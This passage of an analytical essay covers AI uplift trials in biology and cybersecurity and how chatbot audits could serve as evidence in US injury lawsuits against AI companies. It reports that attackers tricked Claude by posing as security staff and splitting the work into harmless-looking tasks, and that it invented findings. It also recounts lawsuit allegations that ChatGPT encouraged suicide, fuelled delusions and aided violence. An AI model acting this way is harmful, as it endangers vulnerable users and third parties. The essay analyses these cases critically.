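Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect, though they overstate it slightly by describing novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate". That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 to just over 17 per cent, which is closer to three and a half times. AI did not raise scores on a virology design task for which every participant received the key scientific paper. The group with AI scored 0.534 and the group without it 0.582. Having the right document may have removed much of the need for AI, although model refusals and an error in the instructions also affected this task.

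Both biology trials used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the models. According to the evaluation group METR (2026), o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One explanation for the weak laboratory results is that novices can't learn practical skills from text, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

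Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer a less reassuring explanation. They read the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice on questions that newer models are more likely to answer correctly. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, add that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If wrong advice was the main obstacle in 2025, the trial is weak evidence of what a novice could do with a 2026 model. But better advice might not remove every obstacle, and only a new trial could show how many more people would finish.

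The attack-planning study shows why an auditor can't measure uplift by grading the system's output alone. Experts who didn't know which plans involved AI judged the instruction in 69 per cent of the AI-assisted chemical plans to be at least equal to an expert's, yet Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift for chemical plans. They counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people writing a new plan and for people improving an old one. After the developers changed the model's training and content filters, a repeat of the test found no material uplift for radiological plans either.

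In the cybersecurity trial, the 18-point gain for novices could be important or due to chance. If half of the participants were novices, each arm had about 39 of them, and the margin of error could be as large as 22 points. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

### How quickly the results went out of date

A month after RAND published the cybersecurity trial, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of giving the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, running on two models available in April. Claude Code solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking and intervened only when a process got stuck. In the original trial, people with 2025 chatbots had eight hours and almost never solved the harder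 challenges.

The retest had no human participants. But nearly everyone without AI had already failed, and the agent succeeded with almost no help, so the uplift on these challenges must now be very large for a novice who can install the agent. Real targets may be harder, because the practice systems had no defenders trying to detect and stop the attack.

AI models have also become better at biology since the trials. On a test of practical virology knowledge in Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI averaged 0.277 and experts averaged 0.222. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 without a human partner. The company says it is hard to be sure whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons, but it applies safeguards as if the model could.

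Developers run their own trials before releasing models, but these are usually small. In April, Anthropic described one in which biologists with PhDs wrote a laboratory protocol, and graders counted the errors, up to 18, that would each have made it fail. Twelve people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors, significantly fewer than six people with only the internet. Ten people using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, while ten using the older Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial had averaged 5.6. The older model probably wasn't better, because trials with groups this small and slightly different conditions can detect a large uplift but can't reliably rank similar models. Mythos Preview working as an agent without a biologist averaged 4.0, so the human partners added little on this task.

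### From volunteers to attackers

The people in these trials didn't want to hurt anyone, and a representative sample of those who do is probably impossible to recruit, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) acknowledges. A determined attacker might work longer, spend more money and find accomplices. But the same determination would also help the attacker without AI, so the trials don't necessarily underestimate uplift.

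Most trials recruit novices, who may have the most to learn but are also the least likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.01 to 0.04 per cent and an expert's from 20 to 25 per cent. The novice's chance quadruples and the expert's rises by only a quarter, but helping one expert adds as much risk as helping about 170 novices. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the five worrying biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September all involved scientists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) predicts that experts will gain more in speed and breadth than in new abilities. Experts may also be better at using AI's advice. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

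A trial can also underestimate what a more skilled user would get from the same model. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, although everyone had received four hours of training. However, participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to test this. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them.

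The trials also differed in their safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests, so their trial measures what the models can add, not what the public products would have added. In the cybersecurity trial, half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40 per cent of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards.

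The control group's search engine may now answer questions with AI. Hong and colleagues blocked these answers, and Zhang and colleagues had participants avoid them, so both trials compare AI with a web that ordinary users no longer see by default. Anthropic goes further and measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. By contrast, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3, in a small trial whose result was not statistically significant. Suppose 5 per cent of people succeed at a task with an AI-free search engine, 15 per cent with the existing model and 18 per cent with the new one. The new model adds 3 percentage points over the existing one, while AI as a whole adds 13. A developer might want the 3-point figure when deciding whether to release the model, but a government preparing its defences needs to know the full 13-point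 increase.

### Doing most of the work

Real attacks can show how much of the work an AI system did, but this share is easy to confuse with uplift. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group used Claude Code, and Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack.

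The uplift is the difference between this campaign and the one the group would have run without Claude, and Anthropic's report contains no such comparison. Suppose 20 hackers would have broken into four organisations without AI, and with AI, three of them break into the same four. The AI has done 85 per cent of the work but added no break-ins, although the other 17 hackers are now free to attack someone else. A less skilled attacker might be able to do everything except write one essential program. If AI writes that program, it may have done only 5 per cent of the work, but the attack would have failed without it.

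Several details suggest that the group could have managed at least some of the break-ins without Claude. It was well resourced and relied mostly on open-source hacking tools. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. The most likely gain was in speed and scale. Claude worked on several targets at once and made thousands of requests, several per second at peak. Ordinary hacking software is fast too, but it usually can't decide what to try next or sort stolen files by their value.

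Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out such attacks. The campaign is weak evidence for this because a professional group ran it. RAND's retest is better evidence, at least for undefended systems. In a later analysis, Anthropic pointed to the importance of the scaffolding, the code and tools the attackers had built around the model to link the stages of an attack. Claude's large share of the work therefore depended partly on the group's skill, which is an interaction effect.

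The attackers also deceived Claude by posing as employees of legitimate security firms and dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. An auditor with the logs could replay those requests to other models. If most of those models also complied, using a competitor's model instead of Claude would have made little difference, though having no AI at all might have made a large one.

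### When the intent forms during the conversation

An uplift trial holds the intent to do harm fixed. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant an attacker's life history and motives to adopt, so their study could not have detected a system that made people more willing to attack. Someone may open a chatbot with a grievance or idle curiosity and begin to plan harm only after an hour of conversation. An auditor who then attributes the intent to the user will miss whatever the system did to encourage it.

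In the cybersecurity trial, novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and attribute it to some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. The participants were volunteers doing a permitted exercise, so criminal intent did not motivate them, but early success might also encourage someone who is only half serious about a real attack.

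The number of people who do harm is the number who form the intent multiplied by the proportion of them who succeed. Suppose that without the system, 10 out of 10,000 angry users form an intent to attack and 10 per cent of those succeed, so there is one attack. With the system, 20 form the intent and 15 per cent succeed, so there are three. A trial that assigns the intent to its participants measures only the change in the success rate, so it would show a rise of half even though the number of attacks had tripled. Such a trial can also overstate the effect. If the system dissuaded half of the would-be attackers but doubled the success rate of the rest, the trial would show a doubling even though the number of attacks had not changed.

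Comparing real attackers who used AI with those who didn't has the same problem, because the AI may have influenced who became an attacker. An auditor should instead start with people, or simulated users, who have a grievance but no plan, and record what they want at several points. Studies with real people would have to use milder outcomes than attacks, as the experiments by Cheng and colleagues did.

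An auditor who has only a chat log could replay the conversation with other models, starting before the first sign of intent, to see whether they would have discouraged the user sooner. But the user may have intended harm long before the log shows it, which also complicates lawsuits over violence by users. The espionage group, for example, hid its purpose from the start. If a conversation begins with questions for a novel and ends with a plan to hurt someone, the user's intentions may have changed along the way, or the user may have invented the novel to get answers.

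## What can this evidence prove in court?

Most audits estimate how often a system does harm across many conversations, but a jury in an injury suit has to decide whether the system harmed one particular person. People suing AI companies in the United States rely mainly on tort law, the part of civil law that lets injured people claim compensation. They have to show that each element of a claim is more likely true than not. Tort law also has its own rules about the user's part in the harm, and these often lead to different conclusions than a statistician would reach.

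### How tort law treats the user's part

Conduct is a but-for cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, makes this claim about ChatGPT in *Lyons v. OpenAI*. Courthouse News quotes the complaint as alleging that the deaths "would not have occurred but for" his "relationship" with the chatbot. The complaint also describes a delusional world that he "was more than ready to believe", so his state of mind may have been a but-for cause too. That doesn't defeat the claim, because an injury can have many but-for causes. The separate effects of the system and the user can add up to more than the total rise in harm, as they do in the invented table of harm rates, but this doesn't matter until the court divides responsibility.

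Courts usually compare what happened with what would have happened if the company had taken reasonable care, in a negligence claim, or had used a safer design, in a defective design claim. They don't usually compare it with a world without chatbots.

California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. Conduct normally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it (the but-for test). The main exception is for separate causes that would each have been enough on their own. Suppose a chatbot and an online forum each gave someone enough encouragement to act. Removing either one alone would not have changed the outcome, so a statistician would find that neither had an effect, but a jury could still hold the chatbot's maker liable.

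A defendant is also liable for harm to an unusually vulnerable victim, so a company can't escape liability by showing that a sturdier person would have been unharmed. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit where this rule could matter. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide. The Shapley value would assign him half of the harm from the interaction between his illness and the system. A court would treat the illness as a background condition and could award him damages for all the harm the system added. It would not make the company pay for illness that he already had or would have developed anyway.

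A later act by the user or a third party sometimes ends the defendant's responsibility, however large the system's effect was. Lawyers call such an act a superseding cause, and whether an act qualifies depends largely on whether it was foreseeable. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, with exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court said that someone whose negligence causes a mental condition can be liable if the condition produces an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, but not if the person understands the act and could have refrained. The makers of two chatbots that raise the suicide rate equally could therefore be in different legal positions.

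Under comparative fault, a California jury can reduce the damages by the victim's percentage of the blame, even in product cases. Only unreasonable conduct counts as fault, so having a mental illness does not, though ignoring a clear warning might. The jury compares a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience. No experiment can measure these percentages, because they depend on how people ought to have behaved.

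### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of defective design and failure to warn, each brought under both negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*, their lawyer cited chats in which GPT-4o allegedly discouraged Adam from seeking help and gave him practical instructions.

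OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause his death. According to Particle.news's summary of the filing, the company cited misuse, risk factors that predated his use of ChatGPT, and more than 100 times the chatbot had directed him to crisis help.

The earlier suicidal thoughts would be a strong defence if they showed that Adam would have died at about the same time anyway. If they only made him easier to harm, they are no defence, because a defendant must take the victim as he finds him. How much this evidence matters therefore depends on what would have happened without the model, which no log records.

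Misuse is a complete defence to strict liability in California only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise, it can at most reduce the damages. OpenAI's terms barred users under 18 without a parent's consent and prohibited bypassing safeguards. But a company can foresee that people will break its terms, and the crisis messages suggest that OpenAI had prepared ChatGPT for conversations about suicide.

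The 100 referrals could have come from a chatbot that kept trying to get Adam to stop, or from one that printed a helpline number and then carried on with the dangerous conversation. In the website tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o's referrals became rarer after the first few turns. A jury would need to know when Adam's referrals came and what else those replies contained.

OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted the chats selectively, and it submitted the full transcripts under seal. The court can read them, but the public can't check either side's account. Both accounts may be accurate, because a log covering many months could contain both 100 referrals and many harmful replies.

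More than 15 months after the Raines sued, no jury has heard their case. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, grouped Raine with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a single judge could take over. Adam's father had opposed the grouping, and OpenAI had supported it. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. On 1 December, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman.

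A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside the stricter rules of product liability, but the families could still claim negligence. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. If only the negligence claims survive, the families will need more evidence of what OpenAI knew and should have done, and the state of the software alone will matter less.

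### When the victim never used the chatbot

A widow is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, who had no part in the conversation. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. OpenAI also raised a First Amendment defence, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the widow's reply that the amendment's protection of speech does not cover the company's conduct.

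In this case, the user was the gunman. His crime is an obvious candidate for a superseding cause, and the victim's own conduct and health are irrelevant to what ChatGPT wrote. To prove but-for causation, the widow would have to show that without ChatGPT's alleged help, the attack would not have happened or would not have killed her husband. Even evidence that ChatGPT helps attackers in general a great deal might not help her if this gunman would have killed her husband without it.

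A company that says it "could not have known" might mean that no employee read the messages, or that nothing in them would have alarmed a careful reader. An auditor could test the second claim by showing the conversation, cut off at several points, to people who don't know how it ended. As a control, the auditor would also need to show them similar conversations with users who harmed nobody. But an audit can't determine whether the law requires a company that recognises a danger to warn anyone.

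### A user with no known history

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Charbel Habib's suit over the death of his son Mathias reached the San Francisco court on 14 October 2026. Mathias was 15 and died by suicide in April. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says in a press release that he had no history of mental-health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If that is right, OpenAI will have less evidence of other causes to cite than it had in Raine. However, a teenager can be at risk without any recorded history.

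The complaint alleges that ChatGPT led Mathias, unprompted, into dark philosophical conversations. According to The San Francisco Focal's account of the allegations, this began after he mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius. In late March he asked the chatbot whether he should kill himself. It allegedly romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. On 22 April it allegedly agreed to schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

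"Unprompted" is a claim about the order in which things were said, so a full log would be valuable for checking it. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Habib says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count doesn't show whether Mathias or the chatbot used them first, or which was repeating the other. A full log could settle that, but not whether Mathias would have reached the same conclusions from the book alone.

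### Which audit fits which issue?

Lawyers have begun to examine AI systems using existing questions from product law. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) lists warnings, defaults, safeguards, foreseeable misuse and alternative designs. Different audits are relevant to different items on this list.

Replay is best suited to showing that a safer design was possible. An expert could replay a plaintiff's conversation to see whether another model would have refused, warned or changed the subject. California doesn't always require a plaintiff to prove that a safer design was possible. Under one of its tests, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The jury still considers whether a safer design was feasible, among other factors.

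The comparison model has to be from the same period as the model at issue. A model released in 2026 may be much safer than GPT-4o, but it doesn't show what a company could have built by April 2025. If the later model comes from the same company, it may also be inadmissible. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs prove a defect by showing that the company later made its product safer, although they may allow such evidence if the company disputes that the change was feasible. California excludes it as proof of negligence but allows it for strict liability. A rival company's model from the same period would avoid both problems.

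The safer design can also be a feature the company already had. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines allege that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. An expert could apply such a block to Adam's logs and find the first message that would have triggered it. This would show how much of the conversation the block would have prevented, but not what Adam would have done next.

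The evidence comes closer to proving causation when the injury follows directly from the system's instructions. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication. If she followed the schedule exactly, and comparable models refuse to write one, the jury has to guess at fewer of the steps between ChatGPT's output and her death. It would still have to consider whether she would have stopped the medication without a schedule.

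Simulated users are more useful for proving foreseeability. If an agreeable model regularly encourages simulated users who are in a manic episode, its maker could have discovered the fault by running the same test before release. The simulated users' unrealistic behaviour matters less here than in estimating rates, because the plaintiff only has to show that the company should have anticipated such users. SIM-VAIL, the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, appeared in 2026, so it can't show what OpenAI knew a year earlier. The company's own test results from before the injury would be better evidence, and plaintiffs can demand them during discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents.

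Logs can show what the user had already written before the first harmful reply, whether the system gave warnings and how the user responded. The same log may also be evidence on two separate causal questions. Fortune (2025) reported that the estate of Soelberg's mother, Suzanne Adams, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that the chatbot intensified her son's delusions and directed them at her. His own estate brought *Lyons*, which a federal judge refused to pause in April 2026 while the Adams case went ahead in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the state case centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case on whether it contributed to the suicide. A chatbot that named the mother as an enemy might have caused the killing without causing the suicide, or caused the suicide only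 because it caused the killing.

### From a group's risk to one person's injury

Suppose a vulnerable user of the agreeable system has suffered the harm in the invented table. Vulnerable users suffer 20 harms per 100 conversations with that system and 4 with the cautious one. If each conversation involves a different person, and the agreeable system never protects anybody, then 4 of the 20 injured people would have been injured anyway. The other 16 would not. The probability that the system caused the injury of someone picked at random from the 20 is

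(20 − 4) / 20 = 80%

Dividing top and bottom by 4 gives the usual formula, in which RR is the relative risk, the rate with one system divided by the rate with the other:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR = (5 − 1) / 5 = 80%

The probability exceeds 50 per cent only when the relative risk is above 2. Some American courts have therefore required more than a doubling of risk when a plaintiff relies on group statistics alone. An injured ordinary user in the table would narrowly fail this test, with a relative risk of exactly 2 and a probability of 50 per cent.

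The calculation assumes that the two groups differ only in which system they used. Random assignment would ensure this, but the groups might differ in other ways if people chose their own chatbot. The calculation also assumes that the harm either happens or doesn't, regardless of when. If the agreeable system made people ill months earlier than they would otherwise have been, the final counts could be equal, and the formula would give zero even though the system had injured them all.

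Assuming that the agreeable system protects nobody can make the estimated probability of causation too low. If that system would have protected some of the 4 people whom the cautious one harms, fewer than 4 of the 20 would have been injured anyway, and the probability would be above 80 per cent. If it would have protected all 4, the probability would be 100 per cent. With accurate rates from comparable groups, 80 per cent is therefore a minimum.

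That minimum applies to the group's average member, and a plaintiff may differ from that average. Suppose half of the vulnerable users have been ill before.

| Vulnerable users | Harms per 100, cautious system | Harms per 100, agreeable system | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 20 | 80% |
| With a previous episode | 7 | 10 | 30% |
| Without a previous episode | 1 | 30 | 97% |

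The rates in the first row are averages of those in the last two. The same plaintiff, if previously ill, would therefore win on the overall figures and lose on the more detailed ones. Dividing the group further by age or sleep could reverse the result again. There is no natural point at which to stop, and each division leaves less data in each group. A court therefore also needs evidence about the individual, such as medical records and the timing of symptoms in the log.

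More basically, nobody has real figures to put in the table. Audits mostly measure replies, and a fivefold rise in dangerous replies need not produce a fivefold rise in suicides. Trials on people could measure injuries, but they are far too small to detect rare ones. The probability of causation also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an ideal system that harms nobody, the probability is 100 per cent for everyone who was injured.

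Group rates are better suited to consumer-protection cases, which a state can usually bring without proving what caused any one person's injury. In one such case, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims that its products were safe, according to Bernard and Hendrix. An audit that showed how often ChatGPT failed would bear directly on whether those claims were true.

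### Getting an audit before a jury

A judge must first decide whether the jury may hear the expert. In federal court, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges consider whether the method is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards govern it and how widely experts accept it. California judges exclude speculative opinions and require that scientists in the relevant field generally accept any new scientific technique.

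Audits meet some of the tests for admitting expert evidence better than others. An opposing expert can rerun a replay of the conversation, which few other kinds of evidence about a conversation allow. The error rate is harder to state, particularly when an AI model scores the replies and doctors disagree about the right score. There are also almost no accepted standards yet for these audits. A court could also reject an audit run through the API because the plaintiff used the website, where the system may behave differently.

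The Supreme Court held in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge may reject an expert's opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. Suppose an expert testifies that a rival model would have sent Adam Raine to a crisis line in nine out of ten reruns, and that Raine would therefore have survived. The claim about the reruns describes the data, but the claim about his survival goes well beyond them. The testimony about the reruns could be admissible and useful even if the judge excluded the rest.

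Judges also control what jurors hear about other possible causes of an injury. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports a dispute over whether jurors should learn of alleged domestic violence in the homes of teenagers who blame social media for harming their mental health. Such evidence might explain the injury without the product, or it might show only that the teenager was easier to harm, which does not excuse the company.

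To rerun Adam's conversations, an expert also needs the versions of GPT-4o in use before he died on 11 April 2025, along with the system prompt, his saved ChatGPT memory and the safeguards then in place. OpenAI released its notoriously sycophantic update about two weeks after his death, so a test of that version would examine a system he never used. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Any copies it has kept could be useful in many cases, since the first plaintiffs to seek coordination told the court that their suits involved the same product and even the same version. The copies would be less useful in Mathias Habib's case, because his alleged exchanges about suicide came after GPT-4o's removal.

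Companies must keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a company loses irreplaceable electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, a federal judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. Routinely replacing an old model probably wouldn't show that intent.

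Access to logs varies by case. In April 2026, a woman obtained an emergency order in San Francisco after alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to keep his account suspended and provide copies of his chats. In the Soelberg case, the early complaints drew on conversations that Soelberg had posted on social media. He chose which ones to post, so they may be more dramatic than the rest.

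As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have ruled on whether a counterfactual audit of a chatbot is admissible or what it proves. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, could have led to an early ruling. The judge let the case proceed, but Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January, before a jury had considered what caused the boy's death.

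### Whose act is an output?

All of this assumes that the chatbot's words count as the company's act. OpenAI's answer in Raine also invokes Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for content that someone else provides. Whether it protects OpenAI may depend on whether a reply to a user's prompt is the user's content or OpenAI's own. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and argue that other people were at fault.

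In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer tries to hold OpenAI responsible for something a user did with ChatGPT's help. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes the allegation that a person who used ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer caused the chatbot to commit abuse of process and practise law without a licence. But a court document has no effect until somebody files it. To separate the user's contribution from ChatGPT's, an auditor would have to find out whether the user asked for those filings or ChatGPT proposed them.

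When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, it included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts, often by including long excerpts of the articles, and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results. X made a similar complaint about Media Matters' test account.

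The charge combines two issues that need different evidence. The first is where the copied text came from. An auditor could give the opening of an article to GPT-4 and to a similar model trained without the newspaper's articles. If only GPT-4 continued it word for word, the prompt could not be the source of the continuation, because both models received the same prompt, however elaborate. The second issue is how often ordinary users get such text, and examples that took thousands of attempts provide little evidence about that.

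For the second issue, the news organisations wanted real conversations. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The news organisations argued that they needed the logs partly to rebut the charge that they had manufactured evidence. OpenAI objected that almost all of the conversations were irrelevant to the case, but estimating a rate requires counting the irrelevant conversations too. A random sample of 20 million would contain about 20 examples of something that happens in one conversation in a million, enough for a rough estimate.

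As of 2 November 2026, the court had not decided the main issue, which was whether OpenAI's use of publishers' work was fair (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

A German court has already held an AI company, rather than its users, responsible for a model's outputs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, and the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in its favour on 11 November 2025. The court found that the models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT had reproduced them in its replies. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for those replies because their prompts had produced them. The court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and operated them, and simple prompts had been enough to make ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics.

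The prompts were simple enough to serve partly as a control would in an audit. A request for the words of a named song doesn't contain those words, so the user can't have supplied them. This reasoning would be weaker if a user had pasted in half a song and tried hundreds of prompts to get the rest, which is closer to what OpenAI accuses the New York Times of doing. The Munich judgment was not final when the court issued it, and OpenAI said that it disagreed and was considering its next steps.
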